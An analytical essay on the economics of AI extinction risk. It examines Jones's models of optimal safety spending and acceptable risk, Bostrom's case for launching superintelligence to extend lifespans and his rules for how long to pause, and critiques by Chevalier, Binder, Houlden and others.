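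The model's recommended spending falls from 5.9% of GDP a year to zero if 10% of the risk can be removed instead of 20%. It also falls to zero if the starting risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

### Why the baseline figure is too high

At $10 million per life, eliminating a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Over ten years that comes to $10,000 a year, or about 12% of GDP per head (about $86,000), and nobody should pay more than that even for complete safety. Yet the baseline recommendation is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, or about $136,000 per person over ten years. That spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 per person.

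The likely cause is the T in Jones's condition. Multiplying by T counts the effect of ten years of safety spending, but the model measures the value of life in single years of consumption, so it counts the cost of only one of those years. Counting the cost of all ten reduces the 3 to 0.3. The first dollar then buys about 30 cents' worth of safety (42 cents without Jones's approximation), and the best budget under the baseline assumptions is zero. With the same correction, the best budget would also be zero in roughly 85% of the simulations with risks of up to 2%.

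The 1.8% needs the same adjustment. It is a share of one year's consumption, so it amounts to about $1,000 per person for the whole period. For the United States that is roughly $34 billion a year over ten years, about a tenth of 1% of GDP.

With the cost corrected, a 10% risk still justifies spending 15.8% of GDP a year, and a 5% risk justifies 8.3%. Risks of 5% and 10% are the two medians from the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Jones also cites. His conclusion therefore holds for someone who accepts the survey's estimates, but at a 1% risk it requires more optimistic assumptions about how much spending can reduce the risk.

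Shulman and Thornley guess that spending $400 billion would cut risk by 0.1 percentage points. That is about thirty times as much safety per dollar as in Jones's baseline, where spending a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk by 0.25 points. In the corrected model, with their rate, a 1% risk and Jones's other assumptions, the best budget is about 1.4% of GDP a year, which would remove nearly 90% of the removable risk. People with the same fear of death should therefore spend either nothing or more than $400 billion a year, depending on whether Jones's or Shulman and Thornley's guess about effectiveness is closer. Shulman and Thornley's guess also covers mostly pandemic measures, so it isn't much of a guide to AI.

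A simpler way to judge a proposed budget is to ask how much risk it must remove to be worth its cost. The table below counts only American lives, valued at $10 million each, and assumes the spending lasts ten years.

| Spending per year | Total cost per American | Reduction in risk needed | As a share of a 1% risk | As a share of a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.85 billion | $54 | 0.0005 points | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 9,200 |
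| $100 billion | $2,900 | 0.03 points | 3% | 0.6% |
| $310 billion (1% of GDP) | $9,100 | 0.09 points | 9% | 1.8% |

Jones now tends to lead with the middle figure. In slides from a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls it "easy to justify" spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, a year. If the risk is 1%, ten years of this spending would have to remove about a thirtieth of the risk to be worthwhile. That is much easier to defend than anything in the simulations, but it still depends on what safety research can achieve.

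### What the world spends now, and what more money could do

The $1.85 billion in the table is roughly what the 13 philanthropic funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) expect to give in 2026, compared with about $570 million in 2025. The total is less than 0.01% of US GDP. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The list also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which may be large.

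More than half of spending on AI safety comes from one organization, Coefficient Giving. In September 2026, its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* put the group's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. The group committed $352 million in August alone. Older estimates of the field's size are therefore badly out of date. A New York Times column from November 2025, reprinted in DT Next's *Future-proofing*, cites the software engineer Stephen McAleese's estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024. Coefficient Giving's total for that year is higher, perhaps because it counts more kinds of work.

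Funding for AI safety may grow. Fortune (2026) reported that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged in March to give away $1 billion within a year across all its causes. Manifund expects about $250 million of the foundation's 2026 giving to go to AI safety. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, a further $40 billion a year depends on two stock-market listings. That would be more than twenty times this year's total but only about an eighth of Jones's 1% of GDP. It would also make safety budgets depend on the fortunes of the industry they are meant to restrain. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that several of the largest safety donors have much of their wealth in AI.

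The AI safety field is short of people and can't hire fast enough to use $100 billion a year, at least not within the few years that Coefficient Giving thinks may remain before transformative AI. Nobody has tried to spend close to that much. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time is its main constraint, and that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". It has responded with larger grants: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization; more than $70 million over two years for the research lab Redwood Research; and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A budget of $100 billion would pay for more than 600 grants the size of Resolution's every year.

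Computing power is easier to buy than researchers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on making AI more capable. In Gan's baseline, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger starts out smaller. This removes about a third to a half of the risk, far more than is needed to justify spending 1% of GDP. But the figures come from a simulation in which Gan assumes that safety research makes later AI less dangerous, and they depend on the assumed strength of that effect.

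The weakest part of the case is therefore still the estimate of how much spending lowers the risk. Lashkari puts two question marks beside Jones's 0.01 for effectiveness, and Jones himself ends his July 2025 slides by asking what evidence exists on the subject. So far he has answered that a precise figure isn't necessary. "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," he told Gilson (2026) in an interview for Stanford's business school, adding that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The break-even table supports him. At present spending, removing one part in 1,800 of a 1% risk is enough to break even, and it is hard to believe that the next few billion dollars would do less. It becomes harder to be confident that the money would reduce risk enough as spending rises toward 1% of GDP.

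### Whether people would pay this much to prevent extinction

Chevalier calls Jones's main conclusion, that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, "incontrovertible", but she doubts the price Jones puts on preventing extinction. Jones treats extinction as the sum of everyone's individual deaths and prices each one at the ordinary value of a statistical life (VSL). Chevalier looks instead at what the United States has spent to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone at once.

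Chevalier uses asteroids as an example. The government has spent about $3 billion, by a generous count, on finding and deflecting them since 2015. Chevalier guesses that this halved the danger, lowering the chance that an asteroid wipes out the US population within ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. Across 340 million people, that saves about 4,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's figure for the same purpose is $7.5 million, ten times as much. The break-even table uses $10 million per life, so at Chevalier's value the reductions in risk needed to break even would all be about thirteen times larger, and a $100 billion budget would need to remove nearly 40% of a 1% risk.

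The asteroid budget may not reveal what people want, though. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of Americans thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defense, and 60% wanted it to be the agency's top priority. She suggests that spending may be low because people mind extinction less than the sum of the individual deaths, or because they are bad at judging tiny probabilities and so don't press for more. The survey fits the second explanation better. Some living people may mind extinction more than the sum of the deaths because they care what happens after them. Jones finds that even modest concern for future generations nearly doubles his baseline budget.

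Jones's model avoids the unaffordable sums that result from applying the VSL to a large risk, because his representative person has a limited income and each further cut in consumption reduces that person's welfare more than the last. The model doesn't establish whether a value inferred from risky jobs is the right starting point.

Jones models the country as one representative person, which also leaves out the question of who pays. In practice, AI companies and governments act separately. Chevalier warns that countries may rely on one another to pay, and that if the United States restrains its own AI industry, other countries may take more risks to get ahead. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroids as the United States does, and other countries spend almost nothing. For 2026, Congress and the president kept the asteroid budget steady while cutting spending on AI risk. Jones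 agrees that the incentives are bad. He told Gilson that AI labs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each keeps racing because slowing down alone wouldn't stop the others. He has suggested taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, to pay for safety research, and controlling advanced AI through international agreements, as with nuclear weapons.

### Whether safety can be bought separately from AI

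In Jones's model, spending changes how dangerous advanced AI is but not when it arrives. Lashkari questions whether the danger and the timing can be separated, because most of the leading proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies develop AI. The economist Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok*, written after the conference where Jones presented the paper. He argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable.

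Gans probably overstates this. Alignment research, monitoring and better security aim to make AI safer without stopping it, and funders now spend more than a billion dollars a year on such work. But nobody has shown that these measures are enough. Even in Gans's model, which includes no pause, safety research can compete with capability research for computing power, and shifting resources from capability research to safety makes AI arrive later.

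Jones assumes that someone will develop risky AI and asks how much to spend on safety. He considers whether to develop it at all in an earlier paper. The safety strategies he lists include slowing down and concentrating on narrow systems for uses such as medical research. He also argues against waiting for AI's benefits before paying for protection. An economy depends on many linked tasks, so AI has to automate nearly all of them before growth takes off, but a single broken link can do great harm. His example is a criminal who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

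If slowing down is the main way to make AI safer, a safety budget leaves out the deaths that occur during the delay.

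## The case that hope of longer life justifies large AI risks

Delaying AI development leads to deaths only if advanced AI would have prevented them. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final version published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma*, 2024), Jones asked how large a chance of extinction people should accept for AI's potential benefits. If AI only makes people richer, his answer is a few percent, at least for people who value extra consumption much less as they get richer. If AI also doubles life expectancy, the answer rises above 25%. Bostrom assumes a far larger gain in lifespan and gets 97%.

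### Why riches alone justify little risk

In the simpler of Jones's two models, society runs an AI that makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. Because the 10% gain is ten times the 1% risk, society should keep running the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

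Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is now worth about six times a year's consumption. He divides a $10 million value of a statistical life (VSL) by 40 remaining years to get $250,000 a year, which he compares with consumption of roughly $40,000 per person. Dividing the health department's undiscounted value for a year of life by the consumption figure in Jones's later paper gives almost the same ratio.

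How soon the ratio climbs from six to ten depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which Jones calls gamma. When gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before society should stop running the AI, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of one in three. When gamma is 2, society should stop after consumption grows by 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total risk of 4%. When gamma is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%. If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2% risk each year, society should stop at a ratio of five. The United States is already above that, so it shouldn't run the AI at all at any of these values of gamma.

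The results differ so much because satisfaction has a ceiling when gamma is above 1. Under Jones's numbers with gamma at 2, a year of life gives satisfaction of 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's American average is 1. The average American gets 6. Doubling consumption raises that to 6.5, a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, and infinite consumption raises it to 7, only one-sixth more than today. Someone who would otherwise stay at today's standard of living should therefore accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death, or about 14%, in exchange for infinite consumption. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually provide much of the same gain, which halves the limit to about 7% on Jones's other assumptions.

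There is no ceiling when gamma is 1 or less. A person with those preferences should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, a result Jones calls "unappealing". He notes that much of the economics literature also uses values above 1. Still, rejecting a value of gamma because of what it implies about infinite wealth is different from measuring gamma. Anyone who thinks gamma is close to 1 can justify large AI risks even if AI doesn't lengthen lives.

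### What longer life adds

Jones's other model treats AI as a single gamble. With some probability it kills everyone at once. Otherwise consumption grows faster from then on, and the mortality hazard may fall as well. If U is the total discounted satisfaction that people can expect, the risk cutoff is:

cutoff = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with successful AI)

For a gamma of 2 and today's American consumption, U works out to:

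U = 7 / (r + m) − 1 / (r + m + g)

Here m is the mortality hazard, g is the growth rate of consumption, and r is a net discount rate, which Jones sets at 1%. The first term is what life would be worth if people always lived at the ceiling. The second subtracts what they lose by being below it, which is less when consumption grows quickly.

Without AI, Jones assumes 2% growth and a 1% mortality hazard, so U is 350 − 25, or 325. An AI that raises growth to 10% reduces the loss from 25 to about 8, so U is about 342 and the cutoff is 4.9%. If the AI also halves the mortality hazard to 0.5%, the first term rises from 350 to 467, so U is about 458 and the cutoff is 29.0%. Faster growth can add at most the 25 points that people lose by being below the ceiling, while longer life raises the much larger first term.

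Jones's cutoffs for three values of gamma are:

| Curvature over consumption (gamma) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With gamma at 2 or 3, almost all of the higher cutoff comes from longer life. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2%, the formula would still give a cutoff of about 26% for a gamma of 2 and 25% for a gamma of 3.

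Jones explains this by saying that mortality reductions are "in the same units" as extinction risk. Both change a person's chance of being alive, so people who care only about their own survival should judge AI by its effect on their total risk of death. If AI brought a 0.3% yearly risk of extinction but cut the yearly risk of death from ordinary causes by 0.5 percentage points, each person would be safer with it, whatever happened to their income.

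The value of a statistical life (VSL) matters much less here than it does for safety spending. If a year of life were worth 12 times a year's consumption instead of 6, the cutoff for faster growth alone would fall from 4.9% to 2.6%, but the cutoff with halved mortality would only fall from 29.0% to about 27%. This is because a gamble on longer life risks some years to gain others, so a higher value of life raises both the possible loss and the possible gain. Safety spending gives up consumption instead, so the right amount depends on how much consumption a year of life is worth.

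This result surprised Jones, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a senior fellow. He cautions in the article that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

Jones's model assumes that the hazard is the same at every age, so halving mortality from 1% to 0.5% doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In real populations, an adult's risk of death doubles roughly every eight years. Halving the risk at every age would therefore be like making everyone about eight years younger, and would add seven or eight years of life. For someone with 40 years left, eight more years would justify an AI risk of at most 17%, even with no discounting. Jones mentions cures for cancer and heart disease, but those cures alone would not let people live to 200; AI would have to slow or reverse aging.

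### Whether Jones counts only the living

Jones imagines a planner who adds up the satisfaction of everyone alive at each date, including people born later. But births enter the formula only through r, the rate of pure time preference minus the birth rate. If the birth rate is 1%, a planner who counts newborns and has a time preference of 2% gets an r of 1%. A planner who ignores newborns and has a time preference of 1% gets the same r, and so the same cutoffs. The table above therefore also holds if we count only people alive today, provided that they discount their own future by 1% a year.

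The 1% mortality hazard fits people alive today less well, because it implies that they have another 100 years to live on average. With a hazard of 2.5%, or 40 remaining years, the cutoff for a gamma of 2 becomes 5.6% if AI only speeds up growth and 40% if it also halves mortality. Adapting the model to people alive today therefore strengthens the case for accepting risk.

Jones also tries a lower discount rate, with r at −0.45%, and assumes that AI brings infinite consumption. If AI doesn't reduce mortality, the cutoff falls to 3.1% for a gamma of 2, because the lower rate makes the future that extinction would destroy more valuable. If AI halves mortality, the cutoff jumps to 91%, because r + m falls from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes the future 11 times as valuable.

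Much of the benefit behind the 91% figure goes to people who don't exist yet. The figure relies on a negative discount rate, r, which makes sense when the planner counts births, because the population grows faster when people live longer. For the living alone, a negative r would mean that people care more about a year of life the later it comes. Their lowest plausible discount rate is zero, which gives a cutoff of about 52% with Jones's original 1% hazard, 10% growth and a gamma of 2.

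### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom's simplest model leaves out consumption and covers only how long people live. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book on the dangers of AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because everyone will eventually die without superintelligence.

Bostrom therefore compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery, and rejects the comparison to a healthy person considering Russian roulette. The healthy person can stay safe by declining to play, but the patient is in danger with or without the operation. Without it, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation concentrates a much larger risk into a few hours, but if it succeeds, the patient gets many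 more years in better health. Bostrom adds that humanity already faces threats such as war and engineered pathogens, which a well-aligned superintelligence could help to prevent.

This is a strong argument against anyone who counts only the lifespans of people alive today and calls a 10% risk of extinction obviously reckless. On Bostrom's figures, the average person has about 40 years left, so a 10% risk of extinction means a loss of four expected years, far fewer than the chance of success adds. To reject the gamble, a critic has to dispute those figures, value later years much less than earlier ones, or care about something besides the lifespans of the living.

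The patient in the analogy has only months to live, though, while the average person has 40 years left. The two cases are equivalent in Bostrom's arithmetic because only the ratio of the life expectancies matters. Gaining 1,400 years instead of 40 is the same 35-to-1 improvement as gaining 17.5 years instead of six months. Someone with six months left might well accept a very dangerous operation. Whether the same person would accept it with 40 good years ahead depends on how much people value the extra centuries.

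Surgery patients also decide for themselves, whereas whoever launches superintelligence decides for eight billion people. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree first. In comments on the forum version of his paper, Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that one can analyze the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defense of the calculation, but it means that the surgery analogy doesn't give an AI company the right to take the risk on people's behalf, although it does give them a reason to consent.

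### Forty years against 1,400

With no discounting, and with every year of life equally good, Bostrom's cutoff depends only on how many times longer people would live:

cutoff = 1 − (years left without superintelligence) / (years left if it goes well)

He works out the cases of 60 and 1,400 years, and the same rule gives the rows between them:

| Years left if superintelligence goes well, compared with 40 without it | Cutoff if life is as good as now | Cutoff if life is twice as good |
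|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 67% |
| 80 | 50% | 75% |
| 200 | 80% | 90% |
| 400 | 90% | 95% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |

The cutoff rises quickly with lifespan at first, then levels off. Bostrom calls his figure of 1,400 years conservative because he assumes that accidents, infections and suicide would still kill people at the rate they kill healthy young adults today. He also leaves out more radical possibilities, such as copying a mind onto a computer and keeping backups. But a lifespan beyond 1,400 years would hardly raise the cutoff, which already reaches 90% at 400 years. With a much smaller gain, the cutoff would be far lower, so the result depends on whether AI can add more than a decade or two.

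Bostrom and Jones agree about how the gamble works, but the table also shows that Bostrom's cutoff is much higher because he assumes a larger gain in life expectancy and a lower discount rate. In Jones's baseline, halving mortality gives a cutoff of 25% if one ignores consumption. Removing the 1% discount rate raises it to 50%, because halving mortality doubles life expectancy and the later years now count in full. If life expectancy instead rises 35-fold, the cutoff is 97%.

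Bostrom's general formula also allows for better lives as well as longer ones. If m₀ and m₁ are the mortality hazards before and after superintelligence, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after, launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when:

risk of extinction < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Making life twice as good raises the cutoff as much as making it last twice as long. Better quality of life matters most when the gain in lifespan is modest. If people would live 60 more years instead of 40, the cutoff is 33% if life is no better, 67% if it is twice as good, and 93% if it is ten times as good.

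Jones's ceiling is a reason to doubt such large quality weights. With a gamma of 2, infinite wealth makes a year of life about 1.17 times as good as an average American year now. The health department's figures imply that people on average enjoy about 83% of full health, so perfect health would make a year about 1.2 times as good. Infinite wealth and perfect health together give a factor of roughly 1.4, which puts the 60-year cutoff at about 53%. A factor of two or ten requires something neither measure covers, such as the expanded mental powers Bostrom has long thought possible, and no one has data on how much people would value those.

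### Why 97% is not an acceptable level of risk

Bostrom has warned against reading the 97% as an acceptable risk. Replying to a reader of the forum version, he said the simple model shows only that, under the stated assumptions, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below that level. The model leaves out how the gains and losses fall on different people and the possibility that people value each extra year less as life gets longer. His more elaborate models include some of this, but he says even those don't imply any particular policy. He also says he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, although he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view.

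Some of Bostrom's wording makes this misreading easy. The table with the 97% figure is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". In the version on his website, he writes that it becomes "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the forum version he writes only that this becomes "plausible". "Plausible" is the better word, because the conclusion depends on assumed lifespans that nobody has observed.

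The 97% figure also doesn't show whether it is better to launch now or wait for a safer system. Jones makes a similar point about his own cutoffs, which he thinks apply once further delay no longer lowers the risk.

The simple model also assumes that superintelligence is the only way to get a very long life. Suppose there is a 50% chance that ordinary medicine, or narrower AI tools, would give people alive today the same 1,400 years without the risk. Their life expectancy without superintelligence is then 720 years instead of 40, and the cutoff falls from 97% to 49%. If the chance is 10%, the cutoff falls to 87%. Bostrom told forum readers that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer for superintelligence. People who want to live for centuries therefore have a reason to support research on aging even if they are optimistic about AI.

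AI could also lead to outcomes worse than extinction. One commenter on Bostrom's forum post argued that a near miss at alignment could leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude. Bostrom's formula can't represent such an outcome because it allows only positive values for the quality of life. If there were a 10% chance of 1,400 years as bad as the good years would be good, it would cancel out a 10% chance of success, and the highest tolerable risk of extinction would fall from 97% to 77%. These outcomes matter more the longer AI could keep people alive.

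Another adjustment works in the opposite direction, because the cutoff applies to the chance that everyone dies, which may be lower than the chance that AI is misaligned (pursuing goals its makers didn't intend). Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and suggests that on his assumptions the tolerable chance of misalignment could be as high as 100%. That conclusion depends on the survivors having long lives worth living under an AI that nobody controls, which is a lot to assume.

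Jones and Bostrom both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a random 10% of people, since each person faces the same risk either way. Bostrom says in a note that his extinction probability can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. By the same arithmetic, people should agree to a lottery that kills 97% of them and gives the rest 1,400 years of life, which hardly anyone would call acceptable. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse than the same expected number of separate deaths, and that this view could lower the cutoffs for acceptable risk.

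### Earlier versions of the argument

Bostrom (2003) had set out the basic argument more than 20 years earlier in *Astronomical Waste*, a paper better known for the opposite conclusion. He estimated how many people could live if humanity settled other star systems. He concluded that someone who wants to maximize the total number of good lives should care about safety far more than speed. For such a person, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

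Bostrom then asked what would follow if only people who exist anyway mattered. If none of the six billion people then alive would live long enough to benefit from space settlement, extinction would take about 40 years from each of them. He said preventing this would be very important but would not override every other concern, because poverty, hunger and disease were disasters of broadly similar size. But he thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of radical life extension within those people's lifetimes below about 1%. Even a small chance of an enormously long life could be worth a great deal, unless extra years quickly lose their value. People who care only about those already alive would then have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

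That balance doesn't always favor speed. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarizes him as holding that the person-affecting view favors faster technology, because people alive now may die before it can save them. But the guide adds that people with this view should fear extinction again once specific technologies give them even a modest chance of a very long life. Someone with 40 years left would lose 40 years in a catastrophe, but if they had a 10% chance of living another 1,400 years instead of 40, their expected loss would be 176 years.

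Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and noted that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. He inferred that spreading safety techniques might not always make the world safer. Suppose the head of an AI company wants to live for centuries and will launch at any extinction risk below 30%. At a 40% risk, the company waits. If a new safety technique lowers the risk to 25%, the company launches and exposes everyone else to a risk they would otherwise have avoided for the time being.

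## How long to wait for safer AI, and what to pay for safety meanwhile

If researchers make AI safer every year, people need more than a risk cutoff to decide how long to wait. Bostrom derives a rule that weighs each year's safety progress against the deaths that occur during the wait.

### The waiting rule

Suppose a superintelligent system is ready to launch and has a probability P of killing everyone. If the launch succeeds, the mortality hazard falls from m₀, which Bostrom again sets at 2.5% a year, to m₁, about 0.07%. Safety research lowers P by a fixed fraction each year. A fall of 10% a year corresponds to a continuous rate r of 0.105, because r = −ln(1 − 0.10).

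For each year of waiting, a person has a chance m₀ of dying and missing the launch, which would have given them (1 − P)/m₁ expected years. In return, the risk falls by r × P, which adds rP/m₁ expected years, and the person also lives through the wait itself. Waiting is worthwhile as long as:

1 + rP/m₁ > m₀(1 − P)/m₁

Multiplying by m₁ and solving for P shows that people should wait while P is above (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Pure time preference, ρ, works like an extra hazard both before and after the launch. It cancels out of the numerator but stays in the denominator, so the full rule is:

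launch once P falls to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + r)

Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year. Under the rule, without discounting, the launch should come when the risk reaches 18.6%, after about 0.7 years. With a 3% discount rate, it should come at 15.1%, after 2.6 years. If the risk starts at 50% instead, the waits grow to 9.4 and 11.3 years, but the risks at launch are still 18.6% and 15.1%.

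The rule also implies that a year's wait is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least m₀(1 − P) − m₁. At a 20% risk, without discounting, that is about 1.9 percentage points. If progress cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, it initially removes about 2.1 points a year, so waiting is just worthwhile, but after eight months it no longer is. At a 5% risk, a year's wait would have to remove 2.3 points, almost half the risk.

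### Why fast and slow progress both shorten the wait

The table applies the rule without discounting. The waits are Bostrom's own results, and the launch thresholds follow from his formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
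| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

The longest waits come at intermediate rates of safety progress, when each year removes enough risk to justify the delay but the work takes many years. If progress cuts the risk by only 1% a year, a 50% risk falls by half a percentage point in the first year. A year's delay is as bad as 1.2 points of risk, so launching at once is best in the model. If progress cuts the risk by 90% a year, a 50% risk falls to 5% within a year, and little risk remains to be removed by waiting longer.

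Discounting matters most when progress is slow. At a 3% rate, launching is better than never launching only if the risk is below 44%, compared with 97% without discounting. Someone who faces a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year should therefore wait 29 years instead of launching immediately. If the risk falls by only 0.1% a year, the wait is 142 years, which for almost everyone alive today amounts to never launching.

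The length of life after a successful launch has surprisingly little effect on timing once it is long. With 10% progress and no discounting, the launch threshold is 15% if people would live 200 more years, 18.6% if they would live 1,400, and 19.2% if they would live forever. Bostrom finds the same leveling-off when he makes life after AI better instead of longer. When people have a lot to gain from a successful launch, they also have a lot to lose from a failed one, so the main question becomes how to maximize the probability of living until the launch and surviving it. The threshold falls to 6% if people would live only 60 more years with AI instead of 40 without it, although the cutoff for launching now instead of never is 33% in that case.

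### How many people die during the wait

The constant 2.5% hazard gives the right remaining lifespan but is about three times the actual yearly death rate. How long to wait depends on how many people die in the meantime, and the derivation above never uses the life expectancy of people who don't get AI.

With 10% progress and no discounting, replacing the 2.5% death rate with the actual rate of about 0.8% lowers the risk threshold for launch from 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait grows from eight months to about 11 years. The death rate of people alive today would rise as they aged, which would shorten the wait somewhat. At a death rate of 1% a year, for example, the wait would be just under nine years.

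A rough calculation supports the longer wait. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.8 percentage points saves as many people in expectation as die in an ordinary year. Waiting a year to lower the risk by two points therefore saves far more people than would die because of the delay, even if AI could have prevented every death that year.

Bostrom's claim that the best delay is usually a few years at most therefore depends heavily on the death rate he assumed for convenience. The claim holds up better if safety research is fast. If research halves the risk each year, starting from 20%, using the actual death rate lengthens the best delay only from 2.6 years to 4.3. The actual rate of 0.8% is also an average, and an 80-year-old, whose chance of dying is far higher, would want an earlier launch.

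### Models that count other costs of waiting

Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom cites as a predecessor, has the same structure, but its planner aims to maximize the chance that humanity survives and gets an aligned superintelligence. Ordinary deaths don't affect that chance, so the only drawback of waiting is that something else might wipe out humanity first.

If that background risk is λ a year, Binder's planner should launch once P falls to λ/(λ + r). With a background risk of 0.1% a year and progress of 10% a year, the planner launches when the risk from AI reaches about 1%, which takes roughly 29 years if it starts at 20%. Someone who counts the lifespans of people alive today would launch at 6% or 19%, depending on which death rate they use. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and how fast safety improves, yet disagree by decades about the launch date, because only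 one of them counts deaths from old age as a harm of waiting.

A third approach counts lost economic growth. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds pauses to Jones's model of an AI that society can switch on and off. In Houlden's example, the AI raises growth to 30% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction while it runs. A six-month pause lowers that yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%.

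In most of the cases Houlden tried, the pause left people slightly worse off. It helped only when extra consumption kept much of its value as people got richer, and then only with a low discount rate or the larger cut in risk. The best result was a gain of 3.27% in the discounted value of the future, while losses were around 0.4%. The pause probably does little for people who quickly stop valuing extra consumption because they would run the AI for only a few years anyway, which leaves little risk to remove.

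Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause and at first found that it was usually zero. The exceptions included a five-year pause that cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6% and a 13-year pause that cut it to 0.27%. In August 2025, Houlden announced that the code had found local optima rather than the best overall pause length, and that pausing is best in more cases under the corrected code. The post still contains the original table, which isn't reliable evidence that pauses are rarely worthwhile. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI could extend lives, so its results don't settle the question for people whose main hope from AI is to live longer.

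### Pausing once the system exists

The waiting rule assumes that a superintelligent system is ready today and that safety improves at a steady pace. Bostrom drops both assumptions in his later models. He expects slow progress while researchers can study only weaker systems, then a burst once they have a superintelligent one. They could probe it, run it under tight restrictions and use it to help with the research. After that, the easy gains would run out.

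In most of his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, then 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The risk roughly halves in the first 1.3 years. He also assumes a 3% discount rate, that life after AI is twice as good, and that people value extra years somewhat less as life gets longer.

If such a system existed now and progress in the five-year stage were 5% a year, the best pause would be 3.6 months at a 5% risk, 1.3 years at a 20% or 50% risk, and 6.3 years at 80% or more. Each pause ends exactly when progress slows in the assumed schedule, so its length is mostly an assumption. The useful advice is to keep pausing while safety work is going quickly and launch when it slows. The risk at launch is also still large, at about 26% for a system that starts at 50%.

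Bostrom then lets the decision-maker speed up the years before the system exists, and he sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally take five years to build, the risk starts at 50%, and safety improves by 5% a year in the meantime. In the model, the best choice is to skip those five years altogether, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

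This works only if the pause happens. In the same example, the launch risk is 26% after rushing and then pausing, 39% after taking the full five years and launching without a pause, and 50% after rushing and then failing to pause. If the pause has less than a 47% chance of holding, rushing gives a higher expected risk at launch than going slowly and never pausing, although it brings the launch forward by years. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, which would make it hard to stop for over a year. The model also assumes that the burst of progress would be just as large if researchers had skipped five years of preparation. The case for slowing down at the end therefore seems much stronger than the case for hurrying beforehand.

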